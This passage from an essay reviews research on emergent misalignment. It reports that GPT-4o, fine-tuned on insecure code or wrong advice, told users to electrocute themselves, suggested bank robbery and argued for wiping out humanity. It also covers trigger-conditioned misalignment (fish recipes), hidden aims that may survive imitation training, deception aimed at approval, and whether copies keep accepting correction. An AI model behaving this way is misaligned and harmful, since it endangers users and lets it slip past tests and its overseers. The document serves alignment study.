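A second group of experiments does test for a change of aim. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

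According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the shocking answers didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. So flawed code alone was not enough to cause them. What the examples suggest about why someone would write such code also seems to matter.

Training on flawed work in fields other than coding can also make a model unsafe. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, collected 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. In tests on 44 unrelated prompts, training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong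 ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

This casts some doubt on Christiano's third claim. One bad tip about brakes looks like an error of ability, but training on thousands of them changed how the model treated people in general. Wang and colleagues traced much of the change to a few directions in the model's activations. Strengthening one of these, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The model may have learned from human text what malicious people are like, and malice may have explained the bad advice better than thousands of separate mistakes did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues that fits this reading. In that work, becoming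 generally misaligned was a more stable solution than learning to misbehave only in the narrow task, and it matched the training data better.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the closer a prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more bad behaviour it drew out. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another, and they think the effect is quite different from a change of persona. If they are right, the damage from a copy's errors would be easier to predict, though it could still extend well beyond the cases where the errors occurred.

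*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 17 to 35 per cent of cases across four models and three kinds of data. These rates depend heavily on the questions and on the model that grades the answers, and a confused model can look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and measured competence and coherence separately. They used it on eight models trained on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, which produced almost no misalignment. This suggests that lost ability does not explain all of the misalignment, although they trained each model only once on each dataset. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

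These results may apply only partly to Bob's copies, whose errors would be a small share of mostly good work. In most of these experiments, every training example was bad, and a model had written the bad answers on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the proportion of wrong answers. With ordinary data written by people, the effect appeared only if training had left the model slightly incoherent or the model had been slightly misaligned to begin with. It was also easy to reverse in their tests, where 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

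But dilution can hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 recipes, of which 10, 20 or 30 per cent were harmful recipes for fish and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The models never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. They sometimes did when a question mentioned fish or the sea, and more often when a larger share of the recipes had been harmful. If the errors of Bob's copies cluster around flooded stations, the copies might pass a general test of character and then misbehave when a station floods.

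The image experiments and the bad-advice experiments are consistent. Random labels have no common explanation, so a network can do little with them except average them out, whereas the bad advice had one, since all of it harmed the user. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that some bad examples contribute much more to the effect than others, so the number of errors in a copy's work may matter less than what those errors have in common.

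### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments could answer, at least in part:

* *Do copying errors have a common explanation, and is it a bad one?* Errors that lean towards the average person, as those of the digital twins did, might make a copy bland. Errors that consistently favour the copy's approval ratings might teach the next model to deceive. Researchers could train a model on an imitator's real mistakes, at the rate at which they really occur, and test it against a model trained on corrected versions.
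* *Does imitation training wear away a hidden aim?* Cohen and Hutter expect it to. Hubinger expects a model that merely looks like Bob to have an objective of its own. Someone could plant an aim in a model, continue training it only to predict people, and see how long the aim lasts.
* *Can an overseer tell why a copy did something?* Christiano's case depends on this more than on accurate copying. A fair test would use hidden side effects that the overseer can't find by inspecting the work.
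* *Do copies still accept correction once they know more than Bob?* Christiano thinks this gets easier as they become cleverer, while his critics expect it to fail at about that point. Tests on weaker models can't fully settle it, because the dispute is about what changes afterwards.
* *How much must developers add to imitation?* If pure imitators can do the work, Cohen and Hutter's argument covers at least the individual copies. If the work takes months of new learning, or training towards a score, the system will no longer be the kind of imitator that they defend.
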